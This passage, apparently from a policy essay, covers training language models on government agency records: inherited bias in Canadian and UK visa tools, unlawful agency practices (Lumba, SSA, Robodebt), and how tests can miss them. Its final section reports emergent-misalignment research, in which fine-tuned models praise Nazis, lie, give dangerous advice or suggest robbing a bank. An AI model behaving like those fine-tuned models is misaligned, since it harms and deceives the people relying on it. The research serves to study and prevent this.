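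Two small Dutch language models fine-tuned on the labelled sentences each had an F1 score of about 81 out of 100. When the researchers replaced some of the biased terms with terms the models had not seen, the scores fell to 55 and 50. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o did better on new terms and found more of the biased sentences, but they wrongly flagged 13 to 19 percent of the neutral ones. The researchers' own system, which looks up anti-discrimination rules and combines the outputs of several models, scored 88 and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent.

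An agency could use such a system to screen its files before training, although the study did not use sentences from case files or test whether biased wording leads to biased decisions. Rewriting biased sentences could make matters worse. If an official refused someone out of prejudice and engineers replace the insulting phrase with a neutral one, they remove the evidence of prejudice but leave the refusal in the training data. Miao and colleagues warn that people could use a rewriting tool to make a discriminatory policy look acceptable.

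### Unequal checks and missing outcomes

Agencies find more problems where they look harder. Suppose 10 percent of applicants in each of two groups submit a false document. Officers check 60 percent of files from the first group and 20 percent from the second, and every check is accurate. They will find false documents in 6 percent of the first group's files and 2 percent of the second's. A model trained on these findings would learn that applicants in the first group are three times as likely to submit a false document. If the agency used the model to decide whom to check, its new findings would seem to confirm the error.

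Canada's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool could be vulnerable to this problem. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the tool looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud or other misuse, and the department uses those patterns to choose new applications for verification. The department does not send the tool's output directly to the officers who decide applications, which should limit the effect on their judgement. But the tool can learn only from misuse that officers have already found.

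Another gap arises because the agency never learns what would have happened if it had decided differently. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose officers refuse 700 of 1,000 visa applicants from one country, and 15 of the 300 they admit overstay. The overstay rate among those admitted is 5 percent, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if none of the 700 would have overstayed, to 71.5 percent, if all of them would have. If officers were wrong to distrust most of the 700, the data would not show it.

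Inconsistency between officers can help here. If applications are assigned to officers at random, a lenient officer will admit some people like those a strict officer refuses. What the admitted people do after arrival is evidence about those the strict officer refused.

### Canada's visa models

Official documents show that Canada built its visa models from past decisions. According to McEvenue and Mann, IRCC trained the first model on more than 180,000 visitor visa applications that its Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017. Staff looked for factors that had almost always led officers to approve an application and turned them into rules, which a senior officer reviewed. IRCC also fed back data on visitors who broke the terms of their stay, but it could collect this data only for people it had admitted.

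IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* confirms that advanced analytics tools can use earlier applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. However, the department's tool for sorting study permit applications uses only rules written by officers, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

The visitor visa system can approve an applicant's eligibility but, like the department's other tools, cannot refuse anyone. When McEvenue and Mann wrote, it had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in over 55,000. Officers reviewed a random 10 percent of its cases each day and agreed with it 99.5 percent of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the model reproduced officers' judgements, but weak evidence that it was fair, because it had learned from officers. Because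 the model could only approve, we can also learn little from the agreement rate about people the model should have approved but did not.

Any inherited bias would therefore mostly mean slower processing and closer scrutiny, rather than automatic refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that officers can assess eligibility 87 percent faster for simple files with the system. It gives the example of certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the previous ten years. Someone whom an officer wrongly refused a few years ago could also miss this faster route.

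The immigration lawyers at Bellissimo Law Group argued in a brief to Parliament that the system may be based on biased decisions. Their examples of racism in the immigration system make inherited bias plausible but do not measure it in the model. IRCC has lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules for problems, including discrimination. The rules have an if-then form, so reviewers can check them and remove any that rely on a suspicious proxy. Reviewers could not inspect the billions of weights in a fine-tuned language model in the same way.

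### Britain's visa-streaming tool

It is less clear how far past decisions shaped the streaming tool that the UK Home Office introduced in 2015. The tool rated each visa application green, amber or red for risk, based on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. According to the immigration inspector's 2017 report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, the Home Office supplied it with data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and updated it using intelligence and feedback from the officials who decided applications. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, adds that it used nationality. These accounts show that officials' experience influenced the tool, but they do not show that refusal rates were an input.

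In January and February 2017, officials in Croydon refused 3.6 percent of visit visa applications rated green, 18.9 percent of those rated amber and 51.4 percent of those rated red. The tool may have identified weak applications correctly, but its ratings also affected how officials handled applications. Red and amber files received extra checks, such as calls to employers. The Croydon office expected an official to decide 75 green files a day but only 25 red ones, which left more time to find a reason to refuse a red file. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend those decisions.

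This made a feedback loop possible. A red rating could lead to more checks and refusals, and officials' feedback could then reinforce the rating. In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge alleging feedback loops and racial discrimination. The Home Office withdrew the tool that August in response. The withdrawal does not prove the allegations, and officials did not follow the ratings blindly. They approved nearly half of the red visit applications, and among people applying to settle in Britain, they approved a larger share of red applications (72.2 percent) than amber ones (62.5 percent).

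The first replacement left out nationality. It classed an application as simple if it met at least three of four conditions, which concerned past travel or residence, the cost of the trip, employment and length of stay. In October 2021, the Home Office brought back a list, authorised by a minister, of nationalities for closer scrutiny. The Home Office welcomed the inspector's view that the current system had "designed out" the old tool's ethical problems. But people could meet the travel or residence condition by having visited the UK or Ireland in the previous five years. For many nationalities, such a visit depends on an earlier visa decision, so past refusals could still influence new cases.

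### Testing with paired cases

None of these government tools was a language model. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on an agency's decisions and tested it for bias against particular groups, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The closest work, *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025), concerns a court and examined a model that predicted the outcome of appeals from summaries of their facts. In 313 summaries, words such as "threatened" and "victim" were associated with dismissal. These words do not refer to protected traits, however, and may be common in types of appeal that usually fail.

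Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, came closer to an agency's work but did not fine-tune their models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose 10,000 times between two invented applicants with randomly chosen characteristics. Both models showed nationality biases. Human participants in an earlier experiment were 28.7 percent less likely to choose applicants who had once entered the country illegally. GPT-3.5 was 34.7 percent less likely to choose them, and GPT-4 rejected them almost every time. Both models are now old, but GPT-4's behaviour shows how a preference that people apply loosely can become close to a fixed rule.

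An agency can test its own model with pairs of cases that differ only in a protected trait. Testers might take n real files, make two copies of each, and change only the claimant's birthplace. The average effect is:

D = (1/n) Σ [p(deny | xᵢ, born abroad) − p(deny | xᵢ, born locally)]

Here xᵢ is everything else in file i. If D is 0.15, being born abroad raises the probability of denial by 15 percentage points on average. Testers should also count how many answers change in each direction, because harm to some claimants and benefits to others can cancel out in the average.

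The test can miss inherited bias. The model trained on districts never receives a birthplace, so D would be zero even though the model denies 80 percent of people born abroad and 20 percent of everyone else. Testers therefore also need to vary proxies such as addresses and names, and to compare results for real claimants in each group. Unequal checks are even harder to detect. If officers investigated a claimant because of her nationality and found a minor discrepancy, both copies of her file will contain it, so comparing them won't reveal the unequal check.

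For some decisions, testers cannot change only the trait. An asylum applicant's nationality determines which country's conditions matter, so changing it also changes the legal claim. Testers would need to choose countries where the applicant would face the same danger, or have a lawyer decide the correct answer for each copy.

The agency should run the test before fine-tuning as well as after, because a model can already be biased when the agency acquires it. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) tested several language models with 1,463 pairs of sentences and found substantial bias in all of them, including BERTje and RobBERT, the two Dutch models that Miao and colleagues later fine-tuned to detect bias. However, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language models for Dutch government use, calls it an open question whether good scores on such general tests lead to fairer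 treatment in work such as benefits processing.

### Whether a consistent model is fairer than a lottery

Even a biased model might improve on a system in which the outcome of a claim depends on which official decides it. McEvenue and Mann argue that AI can reduce the effect of individual officials' biases by making decisions more consistent.

A model that always gives the likelier answer acts like a majority vote of past adjudicators, so it corrects their errors only when most of them are right. Suppose everyone in a group of similar claimants is entitled to a benefit. If adjudicators wrongly denied 30 percent of them, the model would grant every claim. If adjudicators wrongly denied 60 percent, the model would deny every claim, including those of the 40 percent who used to succeed.

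The majority can also be right about one group and wrong about another. If all the claims in the office of Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz were valid and equal numbers came from each group, the adjudicators wrongly denied 52.5 percent of them. The consistent model would wrongly deny slightly fewer, 50 percent, but all of those claims would come from people born abroad.

Refusing everyone would be the most consistent policy in the asylum data, and it would match 87.1 percent of past decisions. Judges who agreed more with their colleagues tended to grant asylum less often (a correlation of −0.82), so making the other judges more like them would probably have meant fewer grants. Without data on the merits, nobody can tell from this study whether that would have been fairer.

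People also get a second chance when a different adjudicator hears their appeal. If two adjudicators each wrongly deny 30 percent of valid claims, and their errors are independent, only 9 percent of people with valid claims will lose both at first and on appeal. If one model with the same error rate decides both times, 30 percent will lose twice, because the model repeats its errors. Repeated errors are easier to find, though, and engineers may be able to correct them for everyone at once, whereas an agency would have to retrain or supervise its adjudicators one by one.

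An agency could instead leave decisions with its adjudicators and use a model to find those who depart from the norm. The asylum researchers propose something similar, with more training and supervision for outlying judges. But a supervisor would need to check an outlier's decisions against the law before correcting them, because a fifth adjudicator who joined the invented office and granted every valid claim would be the outlier there.

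## When the agency's practice breaks the law

An agency can depart from the law in the same way for years, until the departure looks normal in its records. This is harder to spot than one adjudicator's bias, because the records may contain few lawful decisions to compare with the unlawful ones. Courts and official inquiries have documented three examples in enough detail to work out what a model trained on the records might have learned. None of the agencies trained such a model, so the comparison below is inferred from the record rather than tested by experiment.

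### Secret detention in Britain

The British Home Office can detain foreign nationals who have finished a prison sentence while it arranges to deport them. From at least 1991, its published policy was a presumption in favour of release. Under its manual, staff needed strong grounds for believing that a person would break the conditions of release, and had to consider every reasonable alternative before detaining anyone.

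On April 25, 2006, the public learned that 1,013 foreign prisoners had left prison before officials considered deporting them. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), usually called *Lumba*, the Home Office responded with a new, unpublished policy. The Home Secretary later described it to the prime minister as a "near blanket ban" on release. At first, officials made exceptions only on compassionate grounds. In November 2007 caseworkers received unpublished criteria for releasing low-risk prisoners, but the excluded offences ruled out almost everyone. Between December 2006 and July 2008, the Home Office released 15 people.

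Senior managers gave the original instruction verbally, according to *Abdi v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), an earlier High Court ruling in the same litigation. The manual still contained a presumption of release, and caseworkers still had to give each detainee written reasons. In March 2007 one manager explained how they chose those reasons: "We just detain as instructed and choose the most defendable option in our opinion."

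The department also misled the courts about which policy it was applying. This began to come out on May 22, 2008, when a judge dismissed a claim by Cyrus Ashori, whom the department had held for nearly 17 months after he served an eight-month sentence. The judge's remarks prompted the department's lawyer to mention the unpublished criteria, and the judge withdrew the dismissal.

In March 2011 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the department could not lawfully operate a secret, near-total ban that contradicted its published policy. The justices found by six to three that the department had falsely imprisoned Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty. Each man received only £1 in damages because the department would have detained him under the published policy too.

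### A presumption against people with mental illness

The US Social Security Administration decides disability claims in five steps. At the third step, a claimant qualifies automatically if their condition is as serious as those on an official list. If it isn't, officials must assess what work the claimant can still do before deciding whether he or she could hold a job.

From 1978 until at least early 1983, the agency in effect skipped this assessment for people with mental illness. *City of New York v. Heckler*, a 1984 trial judgment, found that the agency presumed any of them who did not qualify under the list could do unskilled work. For claimants under 50, this presumption in effect settled the claim against them.

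The agency enforced the presumption through its quality reviews. A New York state office made the first decisions for the agency, and agency headquarters in Baltimore checked a sample. When state staff allowed a claim because the person could not work, headquarters returned it as an error, and the state office used the returned cases as precedents. In 1978 the state office noticed that headquarters had reversed virtually all such allowances for mental illness. It asked for clarification, and headquarters told it not to grant them.

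A state official estimated that the policy halved the number of disability awards in psychiatric cases. Maurice Osinoff, a psychiatrist who testified for the government, had seen many claimants he did not think could work. But before 1982, he had never seen a younger claimant receive an award without meeting the list.

In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the US Supreme Court unanimously let people join the lawsuit even if they had missed the 60-day deadline for going to court or had not finished their appeals within the agency, because they could not have challenged a policy they did not know about. The trial court had already ordered the agency to reopen their cases. The Second Circuit's *Dixon v. Shalala* (1995) recounts a trial court's finding that, between 1976 and 1983, the agency had also secretly misapplied its rules on whether an impairment was "severe", the test at the second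 step.

### Debts from averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and was public from early on, but many of the rulings against it were not made public. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

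Suppose Mia Tran earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the department concludes that it overpaid her by $200 a fortnight and bills her for $2,600 that she doesn't owe.

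People who received such bills could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016, the tribunal issued decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging, according to a minister in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On March 8, 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The minister said at least 424 tribunal cases concerned the use of averaging.

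The department neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its policy. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in The Canberra Times. A manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily (2023) reported. She had also not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

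The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). By then, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

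### What three models would learn

Suppose engineers had trained three models for each agency while its practice was in force, one on published guidance, one on the agency's decisions, and one on those decisions and the rulings of the bodies that reviewed them. The table gives the likely results.

| Agency | Published guidance | Decisions | Decisions and rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Release unless there are strong grounds to detain | Detain almost everyone | Detain almost everyone, with apparent support from the courts |
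| Social Security Administration | Assess what work each person can do | Refuse younger people who fall short of the list | Usually refuse them |
| Department of Human Services | Depends on whether the scheme's own instructions are included | Average the income and raise a debt | Usually average the income, though the tribunal rejected this |

In the British and American cases, the model trained on published guidance would come closest to the law but would describe the agencies' actual practice poorly. A lawyer who asked it in 2007 how the Home Office treated foreign prisoners would have got the wrong answer, that release was the norm.

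Adding internal guidance to the training data could have made the model's answers worse. Between 1979 and 1982, the Social Security Administration circulated unpublished memos on the presumption. In one, the agency's acting chief psychiatric consultant wrote that separately assessing a person's ability to work would be "redundant" for anyone rated below the top of a five-point scale of impairment. A model trained on that memo would have learned the unlawful rule directly.

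The British caseworkers gave reasons that fitted the published policy, such as a risk that the prisoner would abscond, so their decisions would not have stated the rule they followed in practice. A model trained on those decisions would therefore have learned to recommend detaining nearly everyone and to justify it in the language of a policy that favoured release. A reader could have mistaken its drafts for careful applications of that policy to unusually dangerous people, and only the number of detentions would have looked odd.

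Adding outside rulings to the training data helps only if the reviewing body knew what the agency was doing, and British judges did not know until May 2008. Immigration judges refused Ashori bail several times, and a model trained on those refusals would have learned that his detention was justified. Later rulings would have been more useful, but they contradicted each other. In December 2008, the High Court held that the Home Office could not operate any presumption in favour of detention. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed, and the Supreme Court allowed the department to have a policy on when it would normally detain people, within legal limits. Engineers would have had to make clear to the model which ruling prevailed.

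In New York, much of what a model learned would have depended on whose rulings engineers included. If they had treated the reviews from Baltimore as corrections, the model would have learned the presumption faster than from the decisions alone, because in each returned case reviewers had marked a lawful award as a mistake. Appeals would have supplied some examples of denials marked as mistakes, but the trial judge noted that many mentally ill claimants did not appeal, some because they did not understand the agency's letters and others because they were afraid of the system.

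In Robodebt, about 900 people had debts wrongly recovered for each of the 424 tribunal cases. If the training data contained debt notices and tribunal rulings in that proportion, a model asked to draft a notice would probably average the person's income, because nearly all the notices in its training data did so. The same model might still correctly answer a question about what the tribunal had decided on averaging, because a model can learn to continue rulings and notices differently. An official who tested the model only by asking about the law would be falsely reassured about the notices it drafts.

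### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Held-out accuracy, the usual test score, can differ widely from lawful accuracy, the share of cases in which a model reaches the outcome the law requires. Suppose 100 people with mental illness claim disability benefits and 40 are entitled to them. The agency's presumption halves awards to 20, in line with the New York official's estimate, and the agency makes no other errors.

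| Model | Held-out accuracy | Lawful accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the agency | 100% | 80% |
| Follows the law | 80% | 100% |

Engineers who chose the model with higher held-out accuracy would choose the unlawful one. The other model's 20 apparent mistakes are its decisions about the 20 people whom the agency wrongly refused. More test cases would not help, because they would come from the same record.

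The Social Security Administration made this mistake without a language model. Its officials claimed 95 percent accuracy for the sample reviews that checked whether states followed agency policy. Because the policy was unlawful, a state office could improve its results by denying benefits to more people who were entitled to them.

Even a test against lawful outcomes can miss that a model has learned an unlawful practice. In *Lumba*, both men would have been detained under either policy, so a model that applied the secret ban would have given the right outcome in their cases. Testers need cases in which the law and the suspected practice lead to different results, such as that of a low-risk prisoner whom the government has no prospect of deporting within a reasonable time. British case law requires officials to release that prisoner, but the Supreme Court found that they had released nobody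 on this ground before November 2007.

A random test sample may contain few decisions that reviewing bodies overturned. If a test for Robodebt included tribunal cases in proportion to the number of people affected, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a related weakness: accuracy scores count a wrong legal citation and an unnecessary request for human review as equal errors. It recommends that developers report the two separately. An agency could likewise report its model's performance on overturned decisions separately.

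Another approach is to check a model's answers for contradictions when people don't agree on which answers are correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used it to find clear logical inconsistencies in models that predicted human rights rulings and bail decisions. However, it would be little use against a blanket policy such as detaining everyone, because a model that followed the policy would give consistent answers.

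### Obeying a court in one case only

An American agency that loses in court can follow the ruling for the person who sued but keep applying its old policy to everyone else. Lawyers call this nonacquiescence. Agencies have done it since at least the 1940s, though it is uncommon across the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence*.

Nonacquiescence can be lawful because a federal appeals court's rulings bind an agency only within that court's region, or circuit. The agency may keep its policy elsewhere and hope another court agrees with it. The Social Security Administration did this for a time with its arrest-warrant rule.

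In the 1980s the agency went further and disregarded appeals court rulings even within the circuits that had issued them. Krause (2025) recounts in *Krause Chronicles* that Rudolph Giuliani, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, refused to defend some of the resulting cases. On May 29, 1990, a district court found the policy unlawful. The Social Security Administration's instruction to its appeals staff, *Stieberger v. Sullivan*, lists four Second Circuit holdings that the agency had not followed. One of them barred the agency from basing a decision on a report obtained after a hearing unless the claimant had a chance to question its author.

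Nonacquiescence, an agency's refusal to apply a court's ruling to other people's cases, would give a model misleading evidence about what the ruling means. In Dana Holt's invented case, a court had ruled that nursing a dying parent is good cause for a late claim. Suppose Ruth Vale won that ruling, and the agency paid her but kept refusing everyone else. The record would then contain one ruling, one payment and hundreds of later refusals. A model trained on it could summarise the ruling accurately and still refuse Holt, because it had learned that only Vale benefited from the ruling.

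When an agency follows a ruling in only one circuit, the lawful answer depends on where the claimant lives. If a national model's training files omit the claimant's state, the model will learn a mixture of the two policies. Most of the files will come from outside the circuit, so the model will usually apply the outside policy even to claimants inside the circuit, where it is unlawful.

### How a model could entrench the practice

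In Britain and New York, people who handled individual files noticed that something was wrong. An official in Liverpool wrote in March 2007 that there was no valid reason to detain one prisoner. Osinoff said refusing people who could not work made him "uncomfortable". If a model had drafted these decisions with plausible reasons, staff would have had less cause to study the files and fewer chances to object.

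Both practices changed only after people sued, but the objections left evidence. The British courts relied heavily on internal emails to establish what the Home Office had been doing, and the New York court relied on testimony from doctors and state officials. Staff who only approve a model's drafts would have less to record in emails or recall in testimony.

A model could also spread an unlawful practice to offices that had not adopted it. The Home Office surveyed nearly 400 caseworkers about the secret policy, and about 235 replied. The department said a significant majority thought they could still consider individual circumstances, though the courts later found that the policy had operated as a blanket ban. When caseworkers differ in this way, some prisoners have a better chance of release. A model that always gives the most likely answer would remove these differences, and a new office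 would apply the ban as soon as it installed the model, even if no manager there had ordered it.

The model's decisions then become part of the record. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 60 percent of a group of similar claims, and a model trained on their decisions now decides half of such claims. If it always gives the more likely answer, it refuses every claim it receives, and 80 percent of the decisions in the new record are refusals. That record will be even stronger evidence for refusing when engineers train the next model on it.

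Robodebt shows how many people a single automated error can affect, even without a language model. A minister quoted by The New Daily (2023) said the scheme had 433,000 victims. In March 2026, Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern how the public service automates decisions.

### How a model could expose it

A model trained on decisions could also help people discover a hidden practice. The British policy was hard to prove because managers had passed it on verbally, and the Home Office had no records of the discussions with the minister who wanted it. Testers could have given a model of the department's decisions the same prisoner's file twice, changing only the risk of absconding. Under the published policy, this change should greatly alter the probability of detention. If the model gave 0.99 for a high risk and 0.97 for a low one, that would suggest the risk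 had hardly influenced past decisions, even though caseworkers kept citing it.

An agency could also train one model on guidance and another on past decisions, run both on the same files, and ask a lawyer to examine the cases where the results differ. In New York, those cases would have included many involving younger people with severe mental illness. Some differences would have innocent explanations, such as evidence that never reached the file, so the lawyer would still need to investigate them.

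Counting can reveal the crudest practices. Fifteen releases in 20 months was suspicious in itself, and the New York state office spotted the pattern of reversals in 1978 by looking at its own cases. A language model would be more useful when a practice depends on details that are hard to find in long files, or when there is too much to read. The Australian appeals branch could have used one to search 13,000 tribunal decisions a year for those that rejected averaging.

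However, these agencies had plenty of warning without a model. Home Office lawyers and senior officials raised doubts about the detention policy from May 2006. A draft paper in May 2007 suggested that if the department lost a test case, it could present any change as "forced on us by the courts". Officials willing to wait for a court to stop them are unlikely to act on a model's test results.

Agencies may also take more care to hide what they do. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Purpose, policy and publication* (2011) predicted that *Lumba* would lead to more boilerplate and less honesty. Whether or not it did, the Home Office went on using secret policies. In 2023 the High Court ruled against an unpublished policy of detaining people on their return to Britain so that officials could question them about debts to the health service, according to the same blog's *Unpublished policy and unlawful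 detention* (2023). Mondaq describes another secret policy, which conflicted with a court's interpretation of the department's published policy.

A model is most likely to reveal an unlawful practice if people outside the agency can test it. Researchers could train their own model on published decisions, but in Australia the tribunal rulings that would have helped most were not public.

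## Whether learned rule-breaking spreads to other tasks

A model trained on the unlawful decisions described above would probably repeat them, and it might also break unrelated rules. Suppose its training data contains thousands of cases in which officials ignored a court ruling on late claims. It could learn only that this office refuses late claims, which would harm people like Dana Holt. Or it could learn that rules need not be followed, and then violate a privacy restriction or a spending limit when the agency used it for other work. Experiments since 2025 show that narrow training can have effects this broad, though none of those discussed here used agency records.

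### The insecure code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not told about. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones.

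The model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight test questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had picked those eight because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, and the user's request also mattered.

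### Wrong advice, including legal advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

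Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones, which is worrying for agencies because unlawful decisions rarely look absurd. The grading may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders treated as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Training on harmful legal advice had a similar effect on smaller, open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on 5,400 subtly harmful legal answers. Afterwards, 17 to 25 percent of the models' replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 percent after training on good legal answers.

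Other results suggest that the effect is less general. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In most affected runs, the misalignment appeared late, so they recommend stopping training early, which on average kept 93 percent of what the model had learned about the task. But the task was writing insecure code, so an agency that stopped early might prevent the wider misalignment and still have a model that unlawfully refuses Holt.

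The effect also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment rose and fell quickly as the researchers alternated between bad and good data, which they took as a sign that it might be superficial.

### How much bad data it takes

Most agency records mix lawful and unlawful decisions. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 percent.

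Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found effects at much lower levels of bad data. They added wrong medical answers to an ordinary dataset and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1 percent bad data, the honesty scores of two small models fell, Qwen2.5-7B's by 25 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8 percent. Results on a second test were erratic: Llama deceived less often with 5 percent bad data than with none. These figures therefore do not establish a safe or unsafe level.

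The threshold also depends on how testers prompt the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code.

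Another of their experiments is closer to an agency's record. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. An agency's record would follow the same pattern if the agency decided most claims lawfully but wrongly refused people with mental illness. A general safety test could miss any misalignment in a model trained on that record, because the test questions would not mention mental illness.

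Removing some of the bad decisions may not help much. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45 percent of its answers were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate, and deleting the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered it only to about 40 percent. Training on a random 5 percent of the data produced as much misalignment as training on the full set. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an agency could not reuse one list of harmful records for every model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise found that reducing the share of bad data improved honesty only marginally.

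Training on a record with no errors still carries some risk. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but models also applied the behaviour in settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 percent to between 29.2 and 51.1 percent. A benefits model might similarly apply one programme's strict deadline to another programme that has none.

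### Characters and similarity

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters a model learns from its original training text. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on speech by morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this pattern. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The pattern also became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the model failed any test.

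A simplified formula shows why training might have this effect:

p(y | x) = Σ p(k) p(y | x, k)

Here p(k) is the weight the model gives to character k, and p(y | x, k) is the probability that k gives answer y to request x. If the training data contains answers that a malicious character would give more often than a helpful one, training can reduce the loss by increasing the malicious character's weight, which then also affects answers on other subjects.

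An unlawful refusal is more ambiguous. A clerk who obeys office instructions and an official who cares nothing for the law might both write it 90 percent of the time, while a careful adjudicator would write it 5 percent of the time. Training on such refusals would reduce the weight the model gives to the careful adjudicator, but it would not favour the lawless official over the obedient clerk. The model could therefore learn to obey instructions rather than to disregard rules in general.

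Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The fine-tuned model gave less malicious answers to questions that were less similar (the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73). Misalignment also fell by about half when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. If they are right, a model trained on unlawful benefit refusals would be most likely to go wrong on other benefit claims.

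The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant pattern exists before any harmful training, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. But Li and colleagues found that insecure code and bad medical advice caused different internal changes, and that suppressing the change from insecure code made a model trained on the medical advice worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have supported each theory with different models and data, which makes the theories hard to compare.

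### Why stating the purpose changes the lesson

The teaching control in the original experiment suggested that a model generalises less from bad behaviour if the request explains it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then removed the instruction for testing. In a simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English when tested, often still in capitals.

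They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Training raises the score that the model gives to each word in the example, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is:

−(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model already gives the word. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model then has less to learn, and what it does learn can depend on the instruction instead of changing how it behaves everywhere.

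Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also greatly reduced misalignment from data about harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. For insecure code, a longer instruction telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors had no such effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method also worked at a larger scale, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in a commercial developer's training.

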